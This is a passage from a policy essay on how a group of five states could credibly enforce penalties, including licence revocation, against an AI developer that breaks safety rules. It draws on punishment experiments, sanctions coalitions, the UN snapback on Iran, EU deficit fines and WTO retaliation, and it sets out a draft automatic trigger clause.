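In those games each player decided alone whether to punish, but states can also pay into a common institution that punishes for them. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi tested this in *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good* (1986), with 48 groups of four. Players could pay into a common project and also into a fund that fined whoever had given least to the project. Many paid into the fund, and contributions to the project rose most when the fines were large. Players who trusted others less were more willing to pay into the fund. This is mildly encouraging for a licensing regime, because governments that doubt one another's promises may still be willing to finance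 an enforcer.

But a player can also free ride on the fund. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) studied what happens when these free riders are fined too. Their 100 subjects played in groups of five. In each round, a player could either sit out and receive a guaranteed €0.40 or join a project and choose whether to contribute €0.50. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and divided the total among those who had joined.

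Players in eight of the 20 groups could punish cheats in two ways. A player could pay €0.50 towards a "police" before learning whether anyone had cheated, or wait and pay €0.50 for each cheat they chose to fine. Either way, the cheat lost €1 for every player who had paid. For the first ten rounds, players who contributed to the project but paid for no punishment faced no penalty. From the eleventh round, they lost the same amount as the cheats.

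Over the last ten of the 25 rounds, a majority of players paid for the police 87.5% of the time on average, and individual punishment almost disappeared. In six other groups, the police were the only option, and players rarely paid for them until non-payers faced fines.

This stability was expensive because players had to pay for the police even when nobody cheated. They earned about €0.51 a round under the police with fines for non-payers, compared with €0.79 in the best-paid condition. If everyone had contributed and nobody had paid for punishment, they would have earned €1.05. Traulsen and colleagues deliberately made the police inefficient, following an earlier mathematical model, so a real institution might waste less. The five states could reduce its running costs by using inspectors they already employ.

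### From students to governments

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, give the best indication of how far such results depend on the rules. They ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 people, varying 14 features at once, including group size and the price of a fine. In the first and larger set, the option to punish raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but lowered the groups' earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 (nobody contributes) to 1 (everybody does). The second set showed a smaller and less certain fall, from 0.72 to 0.68. The effect of punishment on earnings ranged from a 44% cut in some settings to a 43% increase in others.

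Whether players could talk to one another was more than three times as useful as any other feature for predicting how well groups did with punishment. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could talk. How much a fine cost the punisher and how much it took from the punished player hardly helped the prediction. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets a group agree on what it expects and keeps its members from punishing one person too much and another too little. The five states can talk whenever they like, so they have this advantage if they settle who will do what before a violation.

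In other respects, governments are worse placed to punish than students are. Gächter reports that people punish less when it costs them more, and that they punish mainly out of anger, with little thought for the future. A minister who has to explain longer hospital queues has much more to lose than a student who gives up a few coins, and anger can fade over months of meetings. Voters may not be angry at all about a missed safety test that harmed nobody.

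Punished students usually could not retaliate against a particular punisher, but a home state can. In the game described in *I Dare You to Punish Me*, players could retaliate over several rounds of punishment. In the opening round, contributors who punished free riders spent the most. In later rounds, spending on punishment no longer depended on who had contributed, and earlier provocations mattered more. The five states run a similar risk if a dispute about tests turns into an exchange of tariffs.

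States that have suffered no direct harm may still help with enforcement. Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *The nature of human altruism*, describe a game in which one player divides 100 units with another who has nothing, while an onlooker with no stake in the outcome can pay to punish an unfair division. When the first player gave away less than half, 55% of onlookers paid to punish them.

The comparisons between rules apply to governments better than the percentages do, because the same kinds of people behaved differently when the rules changed. The 55% and 84% figures don't estimate the chance that a government will enforce a penalty. If students stop paying for a common enforcer because non-payers go unpunished, finance ministries probably will too, since monitoring costs is their job.

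### What the record of sanctions coalitions adds

In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Lisa Martin studied 99 cases of economic sanctions since the Second World War. More states joined in when an international institution had called on its members to do so, and when the leading state accepted heavy costs itself. Martin's explanation for the second finding is that accepting these costs showed the leading state was serious.

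Two of her case studies show the difference. In April 1982 Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, a British territory, and within about two weeks the European Community banned Argentine imports. Ireland and Italy dropped out in May, but the other members kept the ban until the fighting ended. Martin attributes this partly to the Community, where Britain could link the sanctions to a separate dispute over the budget.

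That same year, the United States pressed European governments to stop supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline in response to martial law in Poland, while American farmers kept selling grain to the Soviet Union. European governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and in November the United States dropped its demand. Likewise, if one of the five states has a developer that would pick up the violator's customers, its partners will ask what that state is giving up.

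Institutions also seem to help keep a coalition together. Earlier statistics had shown, puzzlingly, that sanctions with more international cooperation appeared to succeed less often. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000), Daniel Drezner tested two explanations. A large coalition might bargain badly because its members want different things, or it might reach an agreement that members later abandon. His results favoured the second. Coalitions tended to decay as members broke their promises, but those backed by an international organisation held up better.

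Later data resolved much of the puzzle. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset records threats as well as sanctions, and includes many ordinary trade disputes. Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan analyzed 888 of its cases from 1971 to 2000. Their paper, *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (2009), found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones, and that an institution's involvement and a focus on a single issue helped explain when they worked. A licensing body that asks its members to enforce one rule against one developer would have both advantages.

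These studies can't establish whether institutions cause cooperation. Governments may bring a case to an institution mainly when they already agree, in which case their agreement would be wrongly attributed to the institution. Leaders may also seek more partners when they expect the target to resist, which would make large coalitions look less effective than they are.

Thompson's game implies that successful threats leave no sanctions to observe, which can badly distort statistics on how often sanctions work. Suppose a united coalition makes 60 threats. The target gives in at once in 50 cases. The coalition imposes sanctions in the other ten, and three of them succeed. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions finds a success rate of 30%, although the coalition got its way in 53 of the 60 cases, or 88%. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Drezner studied American threats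 over trade, labour and environmental rules. Many disputes ended before the United States imposed sanctions, and these brought larger concessions than the disputes in which it did. Data on threats reduce the distortion but do not remove it, since a target that expects the coalition to stay united may never provoke a threat.

### Compensating the states that lose most

The states in the example all bear the same cost, but real ones would not. Suppose revocation costs the state that hosts the developer's data centres 5 and each of the other four 2.5, so the total is still 15. The host would not act, because even if every state took part, its benefit would be 4. Suppose also that the developer can keep operating from those data centres, so that without the host the other four have only an even chance of success. Each of them would then have an expected benefit of 2 at a cost of 2.5, so they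 would not act either.

If each of the four pays the host 0.5, all five end up 1 ahead. The total payment has to exceed 1 to persuade the host, and the four could afford up to 6. They should pay in monthly instalments that stop if the host lets the developer back in.

The enforcing states should also pay into the compensation fund before any violation. If they wait until afterwards, each can hope that the others will fill it, which recreates the free-riding problem they had over the penalty. The developer's own forfeited deposit could supply part of the money. Payments should follow the estimate of losses made in advance, because a state that expects compensation for whatever it loses has little reason to keep a second supplier.

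Without such a fund, enforcing states might have only a right like the one in Article 50 of the UN Charter. Under that article, states with "special economic problems" arising from Security Council measures against another state can consult the Council about a solution, but the Charter does not entitle them to money.

Zambia was an early case. It was landlocked and sent much of its copper abroad through Rhodesia when the Council imposed sanctions on that country's white-minority government in the 1960s. The Council appealed to other governments to help Zambia, but the aid that arrived did not cover its losses, which grew after the border closed in 1973. In October 1978 Zambia reopened the railway through Rhodesia because it needed fertiliser and had copper to ship.

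After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, 21 states sought help under Article 50 and put their combined losses at more than $30 billion. The Council again forwarded their appeals. Most of the large sums came from outside the UN, through a group of donors that the United States had organised. The group pledged more than $10 billion, chiefly to Egypt, Turkey and Jordan, and the United States separately wrote off about $7 billion of Egypt's military debt. The donors thus favoured the states they most needed, and many poorer claimants got little. Jordan, which relied on Iraq for most of its oil, kept importing Iraqi oil, and the Council's sanctions committee simply took note of the imports.

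In the 1990s Bulgaria, Romania and other neighbours of Yugoslavia also reported heavy losses from sanctions and received little direct compensation. Requests for compensation then stopped as the Council moved from broad embargoes to narrower measures, such as freezing the assets of named people, which cost other states less and so reduced the need for compensation.

The record supports a prepaid fund only indirectly, because the UN never created one. Jordan might have kept trading even with full compensation, since many Jordanians sympathised with Iraq. But 21 claims in one crisis suggest that a right to consult will not reassure a finance minister deciding whether to cut off a supplier.

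### Fixing the shares in advance

States can sometimes divide the cost afterwards. Thompson cites the 1991 Gulf War, which the United States led with the Security Council's backing while other countries contributed cash and supplies. Those contributions covered about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion American cost. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait paid the most. The United States had leverage over both because they relied on its troops, and Kuwait was under occupation. Perhaps none of the five states has that much leverage over the others.

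Bargaining after a violation also takes time. In the example, each state gives up 3 and gets a benefit of 4 when all five act. If a quarter of the harm becomes permanent while they argue over shares, the benefit to each falls to 3, and no state gains from going ahead.

The licensing agreement should therefore contain a formula for sharing the cost. Equal shares are simple, but a small state may be unable to pay 3. The UN bases its members' contributions mainly on national income, and shares on that basis would be easy to calculate here too. Shares based on purchases from licensed developers would track the benefits more closely, since a state that buys more from them gains more from their obedience. Members should recalculate the shares every year or two, because their dependence on particular models changes quickly.

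The enforcing states can exempt the worst-hit member instead of paying it. When the EU banned most Russian oil in 2022, it exempted pipeline oil, on which Hungary and Slovakia depended. This won their votes without a compensation fund, but Russia kept those customers. In licensing, exempting a few hospitals that cannot switch yet might do little harm, but exempting the data-centre host would defeat the purpose.

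### Waiting until enough states have joined

A state may hold back because it fears that it will give up 3 and be the only one to act. A threshold removes that fear by delaying action until enough states have committed. The Montreal Protocol, for instance, could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's use of the chemicals, had ratified it. The five states could set one threshold for the licensing agreement and another for each revocation, so that a revocation would start only when enough members had ordered it.

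With a threshold of five, a state that refuses to join stops the whole cut-off. It would save 3 by refusing but lose the full benefit of 4, so it joins. But the threshold also gives each state a veto. A member under pressure from the home state could block every revocation, and one that knows it is indispensable could demand money for its signature.

A threshold of five would also be hard to believe. If one state refused, the other four would still gain 0.2 each by going ahead, so they would be tempted to waive the rule. A state could foresee this and refuse, hoping to gain 3.2 without contributing.

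The cut-off is worthwhile only if at least four members take part, since with three, each gains only 2.4 and gives up 3. If the cut-off lapses when fewer than four take part, a member that leaves a group of four saves 3 but loses 3.2, so it stays. The other three have no reason to waive the rule, because each would lose by continuing. But one of the five members still gets a free ride, and all five may delay in the hope of being that one.

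The result is also fragile, because the four gain only 0.2 each and a small increase in the cost to any of them could end the cut-off. A threshold gets cautious states to start together, but it must be combined with another measure to bring in the fifth.

### Penalising members that do not enforce

A state gains 2.2 by staying out of the cut-off, so the group can make joining the better choice with any penalty above that. Suppose each state deposits 2.5 with a neutral holder when it enters the regime and forfeits the deposit if it fails to cut off a violator. Joining the cut-off costs a state 3 and returns 0.8, a net loss of 2.2, while staying out costs it 2.5, so it does better to join whatever the others do. If all five join, each is 1 ahead and gets its deposit back.

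Penalising a member raises the free-riding problem again, because somebody has to impose that penalty too. Sigmund describes a possible chain in which those who fail to punish also face punishment, others can save money by leaving that task to someone else, and so on. A deposit shortens the chain if the money goes to the members that did enforce. With one defector, each of the other four would receive about 0.6, so they would gain by insisting that the defector forfeit its deposit.

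The enforcing states could also deny a free rider the regime's benefits, such as shared test results or a vote on new rules. This is better than giving up enforcement themselves. Fehr and Fischbacher explain that when people can respond only by withdrawing cooperation from everyone, a few selfish players can end cooperation in a largely cooperative group. If the others can punish the free riders specifically, even a minority willing to punish can make a selfish majority cooperate.

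Governments have sometimes pressured states that did not enforce. Under a US law that took effect in 2012, foreign banks could lose access to the American financial system if they handled payments for Iranian oil. A country's banks were exempt if the country had significantly reduced its purchases, and the US government reviewed each exemption every 180 days. Japan, South Korea and India cut their imports and kept their exemptions. Iran's crude exports fell by more than half between 2011 and 2013, although an EU embargo accounted for part of the drop.

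The United States could do this because banks everywhere needed dollars and it was willing to annoy its allies. Among the five states, perhaps only a supplier of advanced chips would have comparable power. That state might use its power selectively, so the others would be wise to agree beforehand on when it may use it.

Powerful members are also the hardest to penalise. From 1972 to 1977 the United States openly imported chrome from Rhodesia, despite Security Council sanctions it had voted for. Other governments condemned the imports, but nobody punished the United States, which could have vetoed any penalty the Council proposed. A licensing regime should therefore deny an accused member a vote on its own case and set deposits high enough to matter to its largest members.

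Deposits do not help a group that would rather not enforce. If taking part in the cut-off cost each of the five states 5 instead of 3, they could agree to return one another's deposits.

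## Making the penalty automatic

The five states could return one another's deposits because forfeiting a deposit still required a decision that none of them wanted to make. An automatic penalty takes effect unless the states decide to stop it, so a deadlock or a missed meeting leaves it in place. It is a commitment device, since the states agree to it before they know who will break the rules.

Suppose two of the five governments want to revoke a developer's licence and three do not. Revocation fails if it needs three votes to pass, but the same votes let it go ahead if four are needed to stop it.

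The United Nations, the European Union and the World Trade Organization have all reversed a vote in this way.

### How UN sanctions on Iran came back

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. If Iran cheated, Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary proposal to restore the UN sanctions. The negotiators therefore wrote a snapback into Security Council Resolution 2231, which the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) prints in full. It works as follows:

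1. A party that thinks another is breaking the deal takes its complaint to a joint commission of the parties, which has 15 days to resolve it unless they all agree to take longer.
2. If this and some further steps fail, the complaining party can notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
3. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must.
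4. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions return when the 30 days end. The complaining party can prevent this by reporting in time that the problem has been resolved.

Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*, explain that a veto could not stop sanctions from returning because the Council votes on a resolution to continue sanctions relief, and a veto blocks that resolution. The relief also ends if the resolution gets fewer than nine votes.

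The United States tried to use the snapback in August 2020, two years after it left the deal. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that the resolution still gave it a fixed right to do so. Nearly all the other Council members replied that a state outside the deal could not start the process. The Council's president put no resolution to a vote, and the UN Secretariat did not restore the sanctions list. When Washington announced that the sanctions were back, other governments carried on as before.

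France, Germany and the United Kingdom had a much stronger claim but were slow to act on it. They took their complaint to the joint commission in January 2020 but did not notify the Security Council until 28 August 2025. By then Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, against a limit of 3.67%, and held nearly 50 times the permitted stockpile, according to inspectors' findings in the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025).

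The three governments had reasons to wait. Iran had said it would stop keeping its commitments if the sanctions returned, and for part of the time diplomats were trying to bring the United States back into the deal. But the snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and once that date was close, the governments would lose the option if they kept waiting.

On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the sanctions relief, so the measure failed without a veto. The three governments had offered a delay if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension without firm conditions, and it failed by the same margin. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) quotes Russia's delegate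 as saying, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," but the sanctions returned the next day.

Russia and China reject this. In a Council meeting recorded in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026), Russia argued that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and so could not invoke it, and that they had never properly completed the complaint procedure. It also argued that Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025 and that this removed the whole matter from the Council's agenda. These arguments hardly addressed Iran's enrichment, because a state can contest the procedure even when it cannot contest the violation.

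### Who has applied the sanctions

The EU acted within two days, but it needed a new decision that any of its 27 governments could have blocked. It had promised in 2015 to restore its own sanctions without delay if Iran seriously broke the deal. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1972* (2025) allowed many existing contracts, including those for crude oil, to run until 1 January 2026. Others that applied the sanctions included the United States, Japan and Turkey, according to NIAC's *China and Russia Reject Snapback Sanctions*, while Russia said it would keep supplying Iran with military equipment.

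China mattered most, because it bought about 90% of Iran's oil exports. In *Sanctions without shock*, Kozhanov (2026) expected Iran to keep exporting 1.3 to 1.6 million barrels a day in the short term. Most of this trade already moved through covert channels because of earlier American and European sanctions. But he found that Iran's discount had widened to between $8 and $10 a barrel in late 2025, from between $3 and $6 before. The war that began in February 2026 has since disrupted Iran's trade so much that the effect of the snapback is hard to isolate.

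Enforcement also needs people, and the snapback did not reverse the voting rule for appointing them. The Council's sanctions committee works by consensus. By June 2026 it had no permanent chair, and China and Russia had blocked its reports, opposed updates to the sanctions list and rejected the candidates for its panel of experts, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The dispute spread to the Council's other committees, and members could not agree on their chairs either. The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026) reports that each month's Council president had to act as caretaker.

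Unlike the sanctions, the panel's mandate needed renewing. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the renewal, although 11 Council members voted for it. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the panel had never started work because the Council had not approved any members. France suggested that willing states could set up their own monitoring team, as they did after Russia ended the UN's monitoring of North Korea in 2024.

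A licensing regime that reversed only the vote on revocation would have the same weakness. The revocation would stand, but one reluctant state could leave it without inspectors.

### The European deficit fines

EU countries are supposed to keep their government deficits below 3% of GDP. Under the original rules, finance ministers could impose a fine only if two thirds of their weighted votes supported it.

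France and Germany both broke the limit in 2002 and again in 2003. That November the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked the ministers to move both countries to the last stage before sanctions. Each country could vote on the other's case but not on its own. The proposals fell short of a majority, and the ministers put the procedures on hold. The Commission sued, and in 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the hold, but it also ruled that the Commission could not challenge the ministers' failure to adopt its proposals.

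After the euro crisis, the EU reversed the voting rule for fines. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), a fine that the Commission recommends for a euro country takes effect unless a qualified majority rejects it within ten days. In 2003, opponents could have blocked a fine with just over a third of the votes.

The first serious test came in July 2016, when the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action on their deficits. That finding still needed an ordinary majority, and the Commission then had 20 days to recommend a fine. The normal amount was 0.2% of GDP, about €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal.

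The regulation let the Commission reduce or cancel a fine in exceptional economic circumstances, or after a reasoned request from the country concerned. The Council of the European Union (2016) found no exceptional circumstances in Portugal's case, but Portugal had asked for a fine of zero, citing its past reforms and promising to correct its deficit. The Commission proposed zero for both Portugal and Spain on 27 July, and the Council agreed in August.

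The reversed vote had worked as written, but the Commission did not propose a fine, so the ministers had none to block. The Commission also postponed a proposal to suspend some of the two countries' EU funding, according to EUbusiness, and later dropped the idea.

There were economic arguments for leniency, since both countries had been through a deep recession and a fine would have increased the deficits it was meant to punish. But the same arguments could have been made in 2011, when the EU chose the penalty. When it rewrote the rules in 2024, it had still never fined a country for its deficit. The new fines are much smaller, at up to 0.05% of GDP every six months, which makes them easier to impose.

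### Permission to retaliate at the WTO

Before 1995, a country that won a trade dispute could retaliate only if every member consented, including the country that had lost. In nearly half a century, the members authorised retaliation once. In 1952 they allowed the Netherlands to limit imports of American wheat flour, but it never did.

The WTO, founded in 1995, reversed the rule. Its members set up panels, adopt their rulings and authorise retaliation unless they all agree not to. Blocking retaliation would require the winning member to vote against its own request, so authorisation is practically certain once a case reaches that stage.

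Members have brought more than 600 disputes since then. They have won authorisation to retaliate in roughly a dozen and have retaliated in about half of those. The number is low partly because many losing governments change the offending measure. In December 2015 an arbitrator allowed Canada and Mexico to impose about $1 billion a year in penalties over American rules on meat labels, and Congress repealed the rules within two weeks.

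The winner of a trade case can also sell its right to retaliate. Brazil won a case over American cotton subsidies and in March 2010 published a list of American goods it would tax. The United States kept most of the subsidies and agreed to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers. The United States and the EU won cases over each other's aircraft subsidies and both imposed tariffs, then agreed in 2021 to suspend the tariffs for five years.

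Under this system, the winner automatically gets permission to impose tariffs, but it still has to decide whether to impose them, knowing they will also hurt its own importers. The five states would face the same dilemma if a licence only allowed them to cut off a violator.

The losing side has since found a way to avoid that stage. Members adopt a panel's ruling automatically only if nobody appeals, and appeals go to a standing court called the Appellate Body. Every member must consent to the appointment of its judges. The United States complained that the judges had exceeded their powers, and from 2017 it blocked all new appointments. In December 2019 the court became too small to hear new cases. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a court with no judges, and the ruling can't be adopted while the appeal is pending. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing to the EU over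 its ban on nickel ore exports, and the United States did it over its steel tariffs.

Other members have partly repaired the damage. The EU, China, Japan and some others agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. In 2021 the EU also changed its law so it could retaliate against a country that blocked a case in this way, but neither measure binds the United States.

### Where the decision moves

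In each case, governments that wanted to avoid a penalty used a step that was not automatic. The three European powers waited to notify the Security Council, the Commission recommended a fine of zero, and losing WTO members appealed. A designer should therefore estimate the chance that a penalty will get through every step, including those before and after the vote.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the five states will formally declare a violation, a 50% chance that they will then vote for revocation, and an 80% chance that they will apply it properly. The chance of effective revocation is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20%, which is below the one-in-three chance needed to deter the developer. If revocation instead goes ahead unless the states vote to stop it, and they never do, the chance rises to 40% and the developer complies.

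But ministers also know that they can no longer back out after declaring a violation. If that makes them half as willing to declare one, the chance falls back to 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. The reform has then only moved the argument to an earlier meeting, where outsiders may find it harder to follow.

Reversing a vote helps most when the states disagree. If they all oppose the penalty, they can still vote to stop it. Reversing the vote also doesn't make reluctant states apply the penalty. In the earlier example with five states, if only two cut the developer off, each ends up 1.4 worse off than if nobody had acted. A legal default that keeps the revocation in force does little to help those two if the other three keep buying.

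### Giving the decision to an independent body

Governments can also give the decision to someone who will not suffer politically for carrying it out. Many let independent central banks set interest rates, because a government that promises low inflation may later prefer a quick boom before an election. This is the problem Kydland and Prescott had described.

For licensing, the five could appoint a review board whose members don't run hospitals or negotiate trade deals. Once the facts were established, the board would only have to decide whether the violation was one that requires revocation under the licence. That question is narrow enough to leave little room for bargaining.

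The European Commission had more discretion, because the rules let it weigh a country's excuses. It also negotiates with national governments every day on many other subjects. In 2016 its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, was asked why the Commission had given France extra leeway on its deficit, and he answered, "because it is France". A board that also promoted the AI industry, or needed the developer's goodwill for its next research project, would face similar pressure to be lenient.

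The Appellate Body had the opposite problem. Its judges were independent enough to anger a powerful member, which could then block their replacements. Letting judges stay until their successors arrived, or appointing them by majority vote, would have prevented the vacancies. But a state that strongly objects to a body can still leave the regime, and a board that never considers this may not last long.

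### Laws that require a penalty

National legislatures can require their governments to punish a violation. The United States has done so often, with mixed results.

A 1985 law, the Pressler Amendment, cut off most American aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents signed the certificate every year until 1989, despite growing evidence of a weapons programme. Pakistan was then helping to arm the fighters who opposed Soviet troops in Afghanistan. In 1990, the year after those troops had left, President George H. W. Bush declined to sign, and the aid stopped.

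Egypt's army removed the elected president in July 2013. Egypt was receiving about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, and American law barred most aid to a government that had come to power in a military coup. The Obama administration concluded that the law did not require it to decide whether a coup had taken place, and it made no such decision. It later chose to withhold some of the aid.

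A law that leaves less to judgement is harder for an enforcer to avoid applying. Since 1994 an American law has required broad sanctions on any country outside the recognised nuclear powers that sets off a nuclear device. India announced nuclear tests in May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions two days after the first test. He did the same to Pakistan later that month. The sanctions came quickly, though the threat of them had failed to deter either country.

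The sanctions did not stay intact for long. The law originally had no workable waiver, but Congress began loosening it once American farmers feared losing wheat sales to Pakistan. By mid-July Congress had exempted farm credits, and in October it let the president waive most of the other sanctions for a year. The United States lifted nearly all that remained in September 2001.

The five states probably need an independent board, a reversed vote and a mandatory law. The board helps most at the start, because it takes the declaration away from ministers who would delay it. The reversed vote suits a group whose members disagree. The mandatory law helps after the group has acted, because a minister who would rather do nothing then has to break the law or ask parliament to change it.

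### What automatic penalties can cost

An automatic rule can start a penalty by mistake. Even when nobody disputes what a developer did, one state may treat a late form as deliberate concealment, perhaps because it has a developer of its own that would gain customers. Suppose any one of the five states can start a revocation alone, and each has a 2% chance a year of doing so wrongly. The chance that at least one does is almost 10% a year. With *m* = 6, that is an expected loss of nearly 0.6 a year. If deterrence prevents one violation every ten years, it avoids a loss of only 0.4 a year.

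If two states have to act together and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected loss falls to about 0.02. In practice their mistakes would often be related, because both states would read the same inspection report. Requiring two states also makes it harder to start a justified revocation, which is another argument for giving the task to a board.

An automatic penalty can also be too rigid. The loss from revocation might be 6 in an ordinary year but 20 during an epidemic, when hospitals cannot spare the staff to change systems. Everybody knows the five would be foolish to revoke then. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Susanne Lohmann studied a government that can overrule its central bank but suffers a loss when it does. She found that this arrangement can work better than either full independence or none, because the government overrules the bank only in extreme cases.

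The five states could apply the same idea by charging themselves a fee of 3 whenever they stop a revocation, payable to a recipient outside the regime. In an ordinary year, they would lose 4 + 3 = 7 by letting the violation stand, so they would rather revoke and lose 6. In the epidemic, they would stop the revocation and lose 7, because revoking would lose them 20. A much larger fee would make them revoke even in the epidemic.

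States may also refuse to join a regime that takes decisions away from them, or demand concessions in return. Resolution 2231 limited the snapback to ten years, protected contracts signed before sanctions returned, and included a statement that the arrangement set no precedent for other countries. WTO members accepted automatic rulings partly because they could appeal, and the United States later attacked the court that heard those appeals. An early licensing agreement may have to make revocation automatic only for the worst violations, such as deliberately hiding a dangerous model, and leave lesser ones to an ordinary vote.

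### A draft trigger clause

In plain words, the clause in the licence might read:

1. The inspectors publish their evidence and send it to the review board. Within 30 days the board decides whether the developer deliberately broke a safety rule. If the developer admits it, or the board misses the deadline, any two enforcing states can issue the board's notice themselves.
2. The penalty set out in the licence takes effect in every enforcing state 30 days after the notice.
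3. The enforcing states can stop the penalty only if four of the five vote to do so in public, give written reasons and pay the fixed fee. A postponed or disputed vote leaves the penalty in place.
4. A state can keep a named service running on the developer's model for 60 more days if switching it off sooner would endanger lives. It cannot extend this period, and it cannot use it at all if the board finds the model itself dangerous.
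5. Before the licence takes effect, each state passes a law against buying from, supplying or working with a developer under revocation. The board's notice brings that law into force without an order from a minister.
6. The ban covers the developer's models whoever sells them. It also covers contracts signed after the inspectors opened the case.
7. Members of the board and the officials who monitor the penalty stay in their posts until successors arrive. Licence fees pay for their work.
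8. Anyone who disputes the procedure can appeal to judges named in advance, who rule within 30 days. The penalty continues until they do.
9. The penalty ends when the board certifies that the developer has met the conditions in the licence. The states can end it sooner only by the same vote and fee that would have stopped it.

The 60 days in the fourth provision match the two months that a hospital with a tested second supplier would need to switch. A state without a tested second supplier would have to ask for a longer period, and it should not join on these terms until it has found one.

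### How states could get around it

The clause is easiest to evade before it takes effect. A government that fears the penalty can press the inspectors to keep investigating, or to describe concealment as a clerical error. The 30-day deadline does not prevent this, because it starts only when the evidence arrives. A second deadline, running from the day the inspectors open a case, would limit the delay. The inspectors should also have no power to settle privately with the developer.

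States could also undermine the penalty through board appointments. Letting members stay until their successors arrive keeps an existing board working, but it doesn't help if states never fill the seats in the first place. The licence should therefore not take effect until the board is complete. Governments could still choose people they expect to be lenient, and the best protection against this is probably to give each state only one of the five seats.

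Exemptions tend to grow. A health ministry may list its billing software as essential to patients' lives, and the developer will support the claim. The states could cap the exempt services at, say, a tenth of the developer's sales in each country. They should agree on the list of exemptions before any violation, when nobody knows which developer it will help.

The developer could also prepare by signing long contracts as soon as it suspects trouble, selling through a reseller, or transferring the model to a new company in the home state. The sixth provision deals with these tactics only if customs officers and procurement offices know which products contain the model. They would learn this from the declarations suppliers make when they sign a contract.

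A state might not apply the ban, just as China has not applied the UN sanctions. It could pass the required law and never prosecute anyone under it. The other states could then take its deposit, provided the clause treats failing to enforce the ban the same as openly refusing to.

Finally, a parliament can repeal the law. The five could agree that no repeal affects a notice already published, but in most countries a parliament can undo that promise too. It would have to do so openly, though, and every other licensed developer would see it.

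## Putting the enforcing states' reputation at stake

A government that openly backs down avoids the losses that revocation would cause, but it may damage its reputation for punishing, because other licensed developers may conclude that it will back down next time too. Voters or partner governments may also turn against a leader who breaks a public promise, which political scientists call an audience cost. A government can suffer either loss without the other. If it made no promise, it can still become known as lenient, and a leader can lose votes over a broken promise even when no other developer is tempted to cheat.

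### When a reputation for punishing is worth its price

For now, this section again treats the five states as one enforcer. In the running example, the enforcer loses 2 more by revoking the licence (*m* = 6) than by letting the violation stand (*v* = 4). Suppose that if it lets the violation stand, it also loses *B* in every later year, because developers think it lax and break the rules more often.

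A loss next year usually matters less than the same loss today. If next year counts for a fraction δ of this year, the year after counts for δ², and so on. The later losses add up to:

δ*B* + δ²*B* + δ³*B* + … = δ/(1 − δ) × *B*

The enforcer therefore punishes if *m* − *v* is at most δ/(1 − δ) × *B*.

Suppose *B* is 0.5. At δ = 0.9, the enforcer would lose 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 from a lax reputation, which is more than 2, so it revokes the licence. At δ = 0.7, it would lose only about 1.2, so it lets the violation pass. The two choices are equally good at δ = 0.8.

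δ depends on how patient decision-makers are and how likely they are to remain in office. A minister who values next year at 0.95 times this year, but has a 75% chance of still being in office, will act as if δ were about 0.7. Review board members who serve long terms have more reason to care about later years.

The formula also assumes that developers never forget. If they disregarded a lapse after three years, the loss from a lax reputation would be only 1.2, even at δ = 0.9. Punishment would be worthwhile only if they remembered the lapse for at least six years. Iklé thought the public forgot violations quickly, but a developer's lawyers have good reason to look up how the last case ended.

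The size of *B* depends on what developers would conclude from a revocation. If they would dismiss it as a one-off and break the rules just as often afterwards, *B* is zero and the enforcer has no reputation to protect. An enforcer might therefore punish if developers expect it to act consistently but give up if they don't, even when its costs are the same.

Once the five states decide separately, each may hope that the others will earn the reputation for all of them. Thompson argues, more optimistically, that a state may gain most by punishing in a multilateral setting, because news of its conduct spreads faster there. A state known for defending the law may also find it easier to win support in later cases. In the earlier example, the third state would have supported the revocation without any side deal if *u*, its loss from doing so, had fallen from 1.5 to below 0.5. But a state can earn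 this reputation only if outsiders can see that it took part.

### The chain-store paradox

The formula assumes there is no last year. Reinhard Selten, a German economist, showed in 1978 what can go wrong when there is one. In his example, a chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the rival earns 1. If the rival opens a shop, the chain can share the market, in which case each earns 2, or start a price war, in which case each earns 0.

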